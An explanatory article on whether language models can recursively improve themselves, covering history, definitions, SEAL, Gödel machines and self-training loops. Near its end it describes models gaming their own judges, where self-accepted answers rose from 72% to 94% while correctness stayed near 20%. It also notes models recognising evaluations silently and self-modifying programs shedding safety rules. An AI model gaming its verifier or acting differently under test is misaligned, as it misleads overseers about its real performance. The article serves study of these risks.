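# Whether Language Models Can Improve Themselves Recursively, and Why Some Researchers Think It Very Unlikely

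## What it would mean for a language model to improve itself recursively

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system produces a more capable system, which does the same in turn, with or without human help. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in the 1960s. Today's candidates are large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which already write much of the software that AI companies use to make new models. Some researchers expect that within a few years these models will be able to carry on the process without people. Others think that very unlikely, at least for this kind of system. The two groups are often estimating the probability of different events, because "a language model improving itself" can mean a change to any of several different things.

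### How developers make and run a language model

An autoregressive language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. The network takes in the text so far and puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the single steps:

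P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here each x is a token, and the bar means "given".

The network's computation depends on its weights, which are numbers inside it. A large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. They start out random, and training sets them automatically. In pretraining, the first stage, a training program gives the network a large amount of text, checks how much probability it gave to each token that actually came next, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised that probability. After trillions of tokens, the network predicts text well and has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of programming.

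In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts many tasks, a verifier scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The verifier can be a person, another model, or a mechanical check such as a test suite for code. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits mechanical checks with some recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can tell right answers from wrong ones. He warns that success on such tasks does not imply progress in the other abilities a self-improving system would need.

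Developers normally don't change a model's weights after training. While the weights stay fixed, the model can pick up new methods only from its context, which is the text it receives on each run, including instructions, the conversation and its own earlier output. It loses those methods once that text is gone. For longer work, developers wrap the model in a scaffold (some papers call it a harness), an ordinary program that turns the model into an agent by supplying prompts, tools, memory and control flow. A scaffold might let the model run code, receive the error message and try again, or keep notes in a file from one day to the next.

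Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of the field, give these parts a compact notation. An agent consists of a model, a harness and an environment, the tasks and settings in which it works. A separate part, the improver, proposes, tests and applies changes. One round of improvement is then

Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

where I is the improver, X is whatever it changes, Φ is the feedback that guides it, and k counts the versions.

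X can be just the answer to the current task, as when a model criticises and redrafts an essay. The system itself stays the same, so the improvement doesn't carry over to the next task. If X is the scaffold, the change lasts and may take minutes to make. If X is the weights, someone has to run a training program or edit the numbers directly. X can also be the stock of practice tasks. The improvement is recursive in the full sense only when X is the improver itself, which includes the training code, the method of choosing data, and the research that decides what the next model will look like.

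Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. Companies do most of the work of improving language models today, using their researchers, code, chips and, increasingly, their existing models. A model that helps train a better successor leaves its own weights unchanged.

### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's seed AI

From the beginning, the idea of machthe self-improvement has included both building a successor and changing oneself. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby. People would educate it, teach it "its own construction", and ask it to design a larger and far more economical machine. He expected explosive progress in science to follow, and guessed 1978 as the date. Because a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, he suggested letting it improve itself instead,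 for example by growing larger.

The famous version came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often quote the passage without that condition, though the novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge kept it in *Technological Singularity*. Good also thought that "vast artificial neural circuitry" was the most likely basis for the first such machine,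 a prediction that has held up better than the dates he gave.

Good's argument does not show that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because a machine that can design a better one might make it only slightly better, or take a long time to do so. If each generation added half as much capability as the one before, every machine would design a better successor, yet the total gain would never exceed twice the first step. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) argue on economic grounds that the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find, or if some necessary input limits the loop. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham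 (2026) quotes it in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of sixty years of terminology. The thesis is a substantial empirical claim, and Good's definition of ultraintelligence does not contain it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky did the most to popularise the term "recursive self-improvement". His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) describes a "seed AI", an AI designed for self-understanding and self-modification. It calls a process weakly self-improving if an improver of roughly constant intelligence works on a growing stock of material, as evolution works on genes and human brains work on culture. In a strongly self-improving process, the improvements make the improver itself more intelligent. Yudkowsky knew of no example of the strong kind in nature.

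He thought the AI would first need general intelligence and a working grasp of its own design, and that human programmers would do nearly all the improving until then. He divided the process into stages by who drives progress. At first the AI helps no more than an optimising compiler, a program that speeds up other programs without changing what they do. Later it takes over much of the labour while the programmers supply the creativity. Later still it makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but less well. According to a circulating summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), a process that is good at developing other processes should either flatline or "FOOM" when someone turns it on itself, with anything like human-scale progress extremely unlikely.

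A trained language model fits poorly with the popular picture of a seed AI as a program that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human intervention (as in *Seed AI*, an entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this debate took place). Little of the model's ability lies in its source code, and the same code with random weights would print gibberish. People write source code in parts with names and purposes, so a good programmer can find a slow routine and replace it. The model's ability lies in its weights, which have no labels and no author who could explain why a given number has its value. The model cannot observe its weights directly either, since its input is text and the weights would overflow its context many times over.

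For a language model, self-improvement is closer to an industrial project than to the edit Yudkowsky pictured. The model can rewrite its training code, but the new code makes nothing more capable until someone runs it, on a great many chips if the model is large, and measures the result.

Yudkowsky's scale of who drives progress has held up better as the technology has changed. In June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the company's model Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals. That is close to the stage on his scale where the AI does much of the labour and people set the direction.

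### The bootstrapping argument

The current case for RSI does without a seed AI. It requires only that language models take part in making better language models, by whatever route:

1. Models can do the work that improves models.
2. Better models do that work better.
3. The gains do not shrink too fast from one round to the next.
4. Nothing outside the loop binds: no shortage of chips, data, experiment time or human attention sets the pace.

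If all four hold, AI's contribution alone keeps capability accelerating. Good's passage covers only the first two.

The first premise is the least disputed, because models now write code and run experiments at the leading companies. It is still unclear whether they can do all of the work or only the parts with a clear goal.

The second holds only if the ability that rises is also the one that does the improving. Nathan Lambert, a language-model researcher, doubts that it will be. In *Lossy self-improvement* (2026), he argues that agents are good at lowering a single number, such as a model's prediction error on test text, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together, and that going from one skill to the other is a big leap. Cunningham and colleagues also allow for such a mismatch when they separate "narrow" capabilities, which are useful for optimising AI research benchmarks,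 from "broad" ones.

In the third premise, "too fast" is defined by a threshold in the equation that relates capability to its own growth. Below the threshold, progress continues but slows. For the fourth premise, Cunningham and colleagues list the inputs that could run short: human labour, data, and computing power for training, experiments and running the AI researchers themselves. A shortage matters more when the scarce input is harder to replace. For example, a thousand automated researchers sharing a cluster that can run ten experiments a day will get only ten results a day.

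Someone who rejects only the fourth premise can still accept that models will improve models for years, and that each generation will be better at this than the last.

### Five claims of rising strength

The same name covers at least five claims, and the evidence for a weaker one does not establish a stronger one.

1. One round of gain: a model helps to make a change after which it, or its successor, performs better.
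2. Repeated gain: the changed system does this again, and the gains add up over several rounds.
3. Improvement of the improver: the rounds also raise the system's ability to produce further improvements.
4. Self-sustaining acceleration: growth in capability keeps speeding up through feedback from AI alone, without faster growth in people or computing power.
5. Runaway without people: the acceleration carries AI far past human ability in a short time, and nobody needs to take part.

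In February 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it said had helped to engineer itself. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* (2026), an essay from a US think tank, quotes the announcement. The model is an example of one round of improvement, and people directed the project throughout.

A model can keep improving under a fixed training procedure for as long as that procedure still produces gains. In STaR, one of the methods that Liu and colleagues survey, a model writes out chains of reasoning, a filter keeps the good ones, and developers train the model on those and repeat the process. Scores can rise round after round. But Liu and colleagues point out that rising scores don't show whether the system has become better at improving, since the update procedure may have stayed the same. A direct test would give an old and a new version of the system the same starting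 model and the same budget, then compare how much each improves that model.

LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* defines RSI by an agent's improvement of its own ability to improve itself. It claims that such an agent gets exponentially more from each step, while an agent that merely improves itself makes linear gains. The exponential claim does not follow, because the remaining problems can get harder faster than the agent gets better at solving them, in which case progress slows. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the agent's ability to grow faster than the difficulty of the problems, with the number of people and chips held constant.

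*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes self-improvement with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections. If the number is above one, the effects of a small improvement compound over successive development cycles, and if it is below one, they die away. Speed alone is poor evidence of self-sustaining acceleration, because a system's number can exceed one before anyone notices faster progress, and progress can also be rapid without any self-amplification, for instance when companies buy more chips.

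Nor does acceleration guarantee a runaway. It may come as a spurt and stop at the next bottleneck. The absence of people guarantees even less. Cunningham and colleagues keep a separate term, "R&D automatability", for AI that can make technological improvements as well as human researchers at equal cost, and such an AI might still find each new idea harder than the last. (They also define "intelligence explosion" more strictly than most writers do, as capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Good meant that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, and the looser sense is the usual one.)

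### What people call RSI

In 2026 two researchers at METR, an organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of AI models, sorted the definitions of recursive self-improvement (RSI) then in use. All the definitions involve some feedback from model capabilities to model improvements. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk count any such feedback as RSI. Lambert reserves the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and Favaro and Clark reserve it for an AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The METR researchers gave up on RSI as a technical term and decided to measure the strength of the feedback instead.

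By the loosest definition, RSI is already happening. Willison (2026), a programmer with a widely read blog, defines it as "when AI systems help train their successors". One round of improvement satisfies this definition. OpenAI used the term in much the same way in September, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, while stressing that people still set priorities and judge results. Three months earlier, Favaro and Clark had written "We are not there yet", though models did much of the coding at the company they described.

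For Lambert, recursive self-improvement (RSI) requires a closed loop, bigger improvements from each model than from the last, and no build-up of friction to slow the loop. He grants that models are improving themselves now, but he expects friction to keep the trend closer to linear than exponential, which is why he calls the improvement "lossy". Because he and OpenAI define RSI differently, they could agree on every fact about a laboratory and still disagree about whether RSI is under way there.

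Usage varies even within one outlet. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) applied the term to AI that helps speed up AI research. Four weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) applied it to a future in which each version of Claude builds the next without human involvement. Cunningham records that Clark has since split the term into a "maximalist" version, where an AI designs its successor autonomously, and a "prosaic" one, where the productivity of AI companies compounds. The maximalist version is not necessarily the top of the scale, because an AI that built a slightly better successor alone, once, at enormous cost, would meet it after showing only one round of gain.

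Company safety policies focus on pace instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks AI self-improvement as one of three capabilities that could cause severe harm. According to the post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the framework's "Critical" threshold includes a fivefold acceleration in improvement between model generations, sustained for several months. The post argues that this would be triggered too late and notes that Anthropic chose a twofold acceleration.

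The LessWrong post *What do people mean by "recursive self-improvement"?* also distinguishes two kinds of RSI by what the AI changes. In "easy RSI", AIs replace human researchers and develop other, better AIs. In "hard RSI", an AI turns itself into a new version with the same memories and goals but a more efficient design, by some means other than changing the values of its weights. The post gives the example of a language model that replaces some of its standard internal components with a different type of network and somehow does not wreck itself. The author calls this example completely unrealistic and would not be surprised if hard RSI were impossible for neural networks.

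One reader asked how making a new version of oneself differs from making a successor. The answer was that GPT-5 training GPT-6 from scratch would be easy recursive self-improvement (RSI), while GPT-5 converting itself into something else without losing the information in its weights would be hard RSI. Another reader saw a continuum instead, arguing that Claude Code already writes most of the code used to improve it.

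Hard RSI is an extreme case of recursive self-modification, in which a system changes its own weights, code or training procedure and the changed system makes the next change. It is also the closest a neural network could come to Yudkowsky's seed AI, and doubts about it seem reasonable. Easy RSI requires only that companies keep handing research to models, which takes no new kind of machine. The low probability of hard RSI is therefore weak evidence against easy RSI, whose critics have to argue from diminishing returns and bottlenecks.

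## Rewriting the weights directly, and proving that a rewrite is better

The most literal way for a language model to modify itself would be to edit its own weights. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and a developer could give a model tools to overwrite any number in them, but choosing the new values is much harder than getting access.

### Why a model cannot read its weights as code

Unlike source code, a network has no separate routines that a programmer could find and replace. In many models every weight helps process every token, so changing a few weights to fix the model's arithmetic may also damage its French. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong post by testingthewaters (2026), recounts that researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study how networks compute their outputs, have compared their work to turning a compiled program back into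 readable source code. The comparison is limited because a network, unlike a compiled program, never had source code to recover.

Some targeted edits are possible. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) mentions methods that try to find and change the weights behind a single fact. Making a model better at research is a much bigger job, and nobody knows which weights to change for that.

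A full account of a network's mechanisms would help, and for years the main goal of Anthropic's interpretability team was to produce one. The team hoped to break networks into understandable components and describe how they work together. By December 2026, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), it had come to favour research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so developers need other ways to catch bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar turn away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

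Researchers have had more success with activations, the temporary numbers a network computes while it processes text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions can reveal that a model suspects it is being tested, even when it doesn't say so, but they don't identify which weights to change. Asking the model about itself has limits too. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found that a model can report on a privileged set of its internal representations, while a much larger volume of automatic processing runs beneath them.

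Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is much more optimistic. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, he and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative outputs, counted separately) have one main job, and that only 2–4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the techniques work on those companies' unpublished architectures, but expects at least some to carry over.

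If Cammarata is right, a model might one day work from a labelled diagram of its own network. It would still have to determine which changes to the network would improve it. Human researchers know their models' full architecture and training code, but they find out whether a change helps by trying it.

### SEAL: a model that writes its own training data

SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), a method from Zweiger and colleagues at MIT, lets a model change its weights without inspecting them or needing to understand them. The model writes a "self-edit", a text that specifies training data and sometimes training settings, and an ordinary training program then uses it to update the weights.

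SEAL has two loops, one inside the other. In the main experiment, the inner loop went like this:

1. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, read a short passage and wrote a list of its implications.
2. A training program fine-tuned the model on that list. To save time it trained only an adapter, a small set of added weights.
3. The adapted model answered questions about the passage without seeing it, and GPT-4.1 compared its answers with reference answers.

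The new weights are θ′ = SFT(θ, SE), where θ is the old weights, SE is the self-edit and SFT is supervised fine-tuning.

The outer loop trained the model to write better self-edits. The model wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The program tried each one three times with different random seeds and, for each passage, kept the self-edit that led to the best answers. It then discarded the adapted versions of the model and trained the original to write self-edits more like the 50 it had kept. The researchers had first tried more elaborate reinforcement learning algorithms, but found the training unstable.

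After two rounds, SEAL answered more questions correctly than the same model trained on data from GPT-4.1, a much stronger system. The researchers tested it on single passages and on 200 passages at once:

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and self-edits, before the outer loop | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and implications written by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
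| SEAL, after two rounds | 47.0% | 43.8% |

A better prompt could produce part of the gain without the model learning to edit itself. When the researchers asked the untrained model for a "long list" of implications instead of "a list", its single-passage score rose from 39.7% to 49.3%, higher than SEAL's 47.0%. Asking it to rewrite the passage in a few different ways gave 49.4%. The outer loop still helped with every prompt they tried, adding 2.5 to 11.4 points over two rounds and reaching 55.6% with the rewriting prompt. Further rounds with the original prompt produced smaller and smaller gains.

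A second experiment used visual puzzles from the ARC benchmark and a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B. For each self-edit, the model chose from a menu which ready-made transformations of the example puzzles to train on, how fast and how long to train, and which tokens to train on. The success rate rose from 20% before the outer loop to 72.5% after it (29 of 40 attempts on eight puzzles). The researchers had selected puzzles that the model could solve under the best training settings, and a configuration designed by people scored 100%.

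SEAL's changes also interfered with each other. The researchers gave the model eight passages in sequence, updated its weights after each one, and retested it on the earlier passages. Its scores on those gradually fell, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The model did not collapse, and better versions of the method may forget less, since this one did nothing to protect old knowledge. Still, a system that modifies itself thousands of times needs each change to leave most of its abilities intact.

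The method also takes a lot of computation. Scoring one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, because the program had to fine-tune and test a model each time, whereas scoring a mathematics answer may need only a quick text comparison. One round took 750 of these trials and about six hours on two high-end chips, for a model far smaller than the leading ones. People also had to supply questions and answers for every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in view. This would remove the human labour, but the model would then be tested on questions it had written itself.

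SEAL improves the improver in a narrow sense, since the outer loop makes the model better at writing its own training data but leaves the rest of the procedure unchanged. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a follow-up, defines a self-edit as any executable procedure by which a system updates itself, which could include new code for its scaffold. Both studies limit self-edits to training data and settings, which a fixed procedure then applies, because the full range of possible self-edits is too large to search or evaluate easily. A self-edit that helps one version of the model may also not help the next, so SEAL has to generate and score new ones with the current weights rather than reuse those from earlier rounds.

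### Networks that change as they run

Some architectures build weight changes into the network's normal operation. In test-time training, a program adapts the weights to each new input, usually for that input only. In self-referential networks, the weights produce both an output and a small change to themselves at each step, and the changed weights determine the next output and change. Zweiger and colleagues trace this work to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber and, more recently, to Kazuki Irie and colleagues.

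A network that changes its own weights is, in principle, the purest form of recursive self-modification, but ordinary training from outside still has to find starting weights that lead to useful changes. It does this by rewarding good changes over many practice tasks. The network learns to adapt to similar tasks, much as a language model learns to use its context. There is no particular reason to expect the network to find changes that make it more capable in general, because its training never rewarded them.

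A program can also change weights blindly and keep the changes that work. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews one such system, GENOME, which applies evolutionary operations directly to the weights of adapters. This requires no understanding of the network, but it does require a reliable way to tell better variants from worse ones.

### The Gödel machine

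*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a hypothetical machine that rewrites itself only after it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. Both belong to the code it may rewrite. It also has a set of axioms, which describe its hardware, its starting code, whatever people know about its environment, and its goal. The goal is a utility function, typically the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

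u = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

Here r is the reward at each step, t is the current time, T is the end of the machine's lifetime, and E means "expected value". Computing uses up some of the time left before T, so a slow improvement can result in less total reward than no improvement.

While the first program works on problems, the second generates candidate rewrites and attempts to prove this about one of them:

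u(rewrite now) > u(keep the present code and go on searching)

When the machine finds a proof, it carries out the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher. The right-hand side includes every better rewrite the machine might find later, so a proof shows that rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the machine's resources.

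This kind of proof is realistic for some software. For example, a machine could prove that a new sorting routine gives the same results as the old one in fewer steps. To prove that a rewrite of a language model is better, the machine would need axioms about what people will ask and what makes an answer good, and would then have to prove how billions of weights behave on those requests. Nobody has written such axioms or built a full Gödel machine.

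Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine will also miss some real improvements. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine can't prove some improvements however long it searches. Other improvements have proofs that are too long to find with finite time and memory. Schmidhuber answers that people can't do much about an unprovable improvement either. But people often adopt improvements without proof. AI companies, for example, choose training methods because they worked in experiments.

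### Undecidability and the Löbian obstacle

Even with perfect axioms, no general procedure could sort good rewrites from bad ones. This follows from Rice's theorem. If a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can correctly tell for every program whether it has that property.

No algorithm can always tell whether a new program is better than the current one. Suppose a checker could. Take any program A, and a program B that is better than the current one. Write a new program that runs A, ignores the result, and then behaves like B. This new program is an improvement exactly when A eventually stops, because otherwise it never does anything useful. The checker could therefore tell whether any program stops, which Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do.

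Rice's theorem is a weaker objection to self-improvement than it may seem. It rules out a checker that works on every program, but a self-improving system only has to find some changes it can check. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to a language model with a fixed limit on its input and output, because such a model always stops and one could in principle test it on every possible input. Testing them all is impossible in practice, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

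The Löbian obstacle concerns trust in a successor. Suppose a machine acts only on what it can prove from its axioms, and is considering whether to build a faster machine with the same axioms and the same rule. It can't check all the successor's future proofs in advance, so it tries to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem prevents this, because a system of axioms can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. If it could prove this for every statement, including "0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1.

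A consistent machine therefore cannot give such a guarantee for a successor that reasons exactly as it does. It can give one for a successor with weaker axioms, but that successor could do the same only for a still weaker one, so each generation would lose reasoning power. Zhang and colleagues credit a 2013 paper by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff with applying this limit to self-improving systems. They also cite a partial workaround, in which a system assigns probabilities to statements about its own reasoning instead of requiring certainty.

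Language models act without proofs, and so do the people who train them. The obstacle would matter most to someone who demanded certainty that a whole line of successors would keep the same goals. A research programme that accepts some risk of error can proceed without that certainty.

### The introspection threshold

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines below some minimum size can build only simpler machines, while those above it can build equally or more complex ones. His design for a self-reproducing machine had a constructor, a copier, a controller, and a written description of all three. In July 2026 Zhang and colleagues returned to this idea and proposed a similar threshold for self-improvement. They argue that to cross it, a system must be able to simulate and evaluate its own operation. They call this ability introspection but make no claim about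 consciousness.

Zhang and colleagues start from Kleene's second recursion theorem, which applies to any computable procedure f that turns one program into another and always finishes. For each such f, some program e behaves exactly as f(e) does, as if e had access to its own source code. They choose an f that simulates a program for at most T steps, evaluates the run, and modifies the program accordingly. The theorem then guarantees that some program does all this to itself.

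Zhang and colleagues then prove that a program of this form can turn itself into any other program through a finite series of changes. They also prove a converse, that any finite, self-contained program with this ability must contain a description of itself and something that can read and carry out that description. Neither result shows that the changes improve the program, because "any other program" includes worse ones. It also includes programs without the original safety rules, so they conclude that such rules must be enforced by something outside the system that the system cannot edit.

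The threshold is a conjecture, and the argument that language models fall below it rests on analogy and a review of experiments. In one experiment, a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, which suggests that the first had some information about itself that the second lacked. A study of 21 models found no such advantage. Zhang and colleagues call what models have "quasi-introspection". They note that a model cannot access all its weights while it runs, and that a single pass through the network allows only a limited amount of computation. They acknowledge that their conclusion about current models does not follow from Kleene's theorem.

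There are good reasons to doubt that the threshold limits language models much. Improvement requires far less than the ability to become any program, as SEAL shows on a small scale. Zhang and colleagues also argue that a network can describe its weights only approximately, so errors would build up over repeated cycles. That applies if the network has to hold the description in its activations, but the weights on disk are a finite string of bits that any computer can copy perfectly. Developers can also produce a model again from its training code and data, which are another description of it and much easier to edit. An AI system with access to all of these, and permission to run copies of itself, has much of what von Neumann's machine had, but it still lacks a way to predict what a change will do without trying it.

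### Testing instead of proof

Zhang and colleagues find that working self-improving systems, including the Darwin Gödel Machine, use statistical estimates and benchmark scores instead of the proofs required by the original Gödel machine. A system tries a change, runs the old and new versions on the same tasks, and keeps the one that scores better. This can produce steady progress as long as the good changes it accepts outweigh the bad ones. Evolution produced human brains without any proof that each change was an improvement. The impossibility of general proof is therefore a poor reason to think recursive self-improvement unlikely.

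Testing can miss errors, and repeated rounds of self-improvement make this more likely. If a system passes 3,000 independent trials without a serious failure, developers can be about 95% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 similar trials, but a widely used model may face millions of requests a day. If each round of self-improvement has a 1% chance of letting in a harmful change, a hundred rounds have about a 63% chance of letting in at least one. Developers can restore an earlier version, but only after somebody notices the harm.

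Testing many candidates also makes lucky ones look better than they are. Suppose a system tries a hundred variants that are all equally good, and chance moves each score by about one point. The highest score will on average be about 2.5 points too high. Retesting the winner on fresh tasks removes this bias but takes more tasks and computing time.

A test also covers only what its designers thought to include. SEAL's updates would have looked like improvements on a test of each new passage alone, even as its memory of earlier passages got worse. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and adding more questions of the same kind would not fix that. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was under evaluation without saying so.

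Recursive self-improvement depends on skill at producing further improvements, which is the hardest ability to test. To measure it, researchers must first let each version make improvements of its own. Trying a self-edit in SEAL took less than a minute, but if the change is a new way of training a large model, every trial may require another training run. A test that stops after two generations will also miss any flaw that appears only after three.

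## Training on the model's own outputs

SEAL belongs to a larger family of methods in which a language model produces its own training data. Most of them run the same loop:

1. The model generates several answers to each of a set of problems.
2. A verifier scores the answers.
3. A program keeps the answers with the best scores.
4. A training program adjusts the weights to make such answers more likely.
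5. The new model starts again at step 1.

The simplest versions train the model on the kept answers as if an expert had written them. Versions based on reinforcement learning also make low-scoring answers less likely. In both, the model generates candidate answers and the verifier determines which ones the model learns to imitate. If the verifier accepted every answer, the model would only learn to keep answering as it already does. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, therefore calls the quality of the filter a critical bottleneck.

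### The generation-verification gap

Checking a finished sudoku is easier than filling one in, and a model may likewise recognise good answers more reliably than it writes them. The generation-verification gap is the amount by which a model judges answers better than it produces them. One way to define it is by what the model's own filter does to the average quality of its answers:

gap = E[u(y) | the verifier accepts y] − E[u(y)]

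Here y is an answer drawn from the model, u(y) is its true quality, and E is again the expected value. The same formula applies to an outside verifier such as a test suite.

If answers are simply right or wrong, three numbers settle the matter. Let p be the share of answers that are right, t the chance that the verifier accepts a right answer, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of right answers among the accepted ones is

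p′ = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

and the gap is p′ − p. It is positive whenever t is larger than f, so even a poor verifier can help.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and its verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Then 75% of the accepted answers are right. If training makes the model answer like the accepted set, and the verifier stays as good as it was, the model's accuracy rises to 75% after one round, 90% after two and about 96% after three. The gains shrink from 25 points to 15 to about 6 because fewer mistakes are left to remove. To keep improving, the model needs harder problems and a verifier that can still judge the answers to them.

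### Known answers and majority votes

STaR (2022), the early method that filtered a model's chains of reasoning, kept those that ended in the known correct answer. This verifier is hard to fool, although it lets through bad reasoning that reaches the right answer by luck. The main limit of methods like STaR is that they need problems people have already solved. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) points out that they offer no direct path beyond those known answers.

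A majority vote needs no known answers. The model answers the same question several times, and the commonest answer becomes the label for training. How well this works depends on what the model already tends to say. Take yes-or-no questions and five independent votes. If each vote is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p′ = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Suppose that training then makes a single answer as accurate as the majority was, and that the loop runs twice:

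| Questions | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model usually right | 60% | 68% | 81% |
| Model usually wrong | 40% | 32% | 19% |
| Even mix of the two | 50% | 50% | 50% |

On the even mix, the model gains nothing on average, because it becomes more consistent on every question, including those it usually gets wrong. Voting raises the average only if the model's most common answer is initially right on more than half of the questions. Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because the wrong answers scatter and the right one can win with 30% of the votes. Mathematics problems with a numerical answer are often like this.

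Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, combined voting with problems that the model sets itself. They made two copies of one model, a Challenger that writes mathematics problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each problem ten times, and the Challenger's reward is

r = 1 − 2|p̂ − ½|

where p̂ is the share of answers that agree with the commonest one. (The Challenger also pays a penalty for repeating itself.) The reward is highest when the Solver is split down the middle. The Solver then trains on problems where three to seven of its ten answers agreed. This leaves out problems that are too easy, and also those where so few answers agree that the problem may be unclear or the label wrong.

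The researchers ran the loop on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and used Google's Gemini to check a sample of the labels:

| Round | Average mathematics score | Labels that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.6 | |
| 1 | 48.1 | 71.0% |
| 2 | 48.4 | 56.2% |
| 3 | 49.1 | 48.8% |
| 4 | 46.5 | 42.2% |

Most of the gain came in the first round, and by the fourth the score was falling. Smaller models peaked earlier. Bad labels are only part of the explanation, because a model with 0.6 billion weights began to decline while about 71% of its labels were still correct. Huang and colleagues suspect a form of model collapse, the loss of variety in models trained on model output. *R-Diverse* (2026) more specifically traces the decline to the penalty for repetition, which compares only the wording of problems, and only within one batch. The Challenger can therefore repeat problems from earlier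 batches or reuse the same reasoning in new words.

Such reversals are common. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cites a self-play study that found collapse is the default if either of two safeguards fails: control over what enters the training set, and a reward tied to something real.

### When a model learns to fool its own judge

For essays or advice there may be no common answer to vote for. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan and colleagues had the model grade its own responses, then trained it to prefer the highest-scoring response to the lowest. Such training improves the model only while its grades distinguish good answers from bad, and it also pushes the model toward answers that it grades too highly.

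*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) measured how far this can go. Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and training pushed it towards the answers it had accepted. Zhou also compared every answer with the true solution but did not feed the results back to the model. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by using an answer format that suppressed written reasoning.

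The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%. The share that were right stayed at about 20%.

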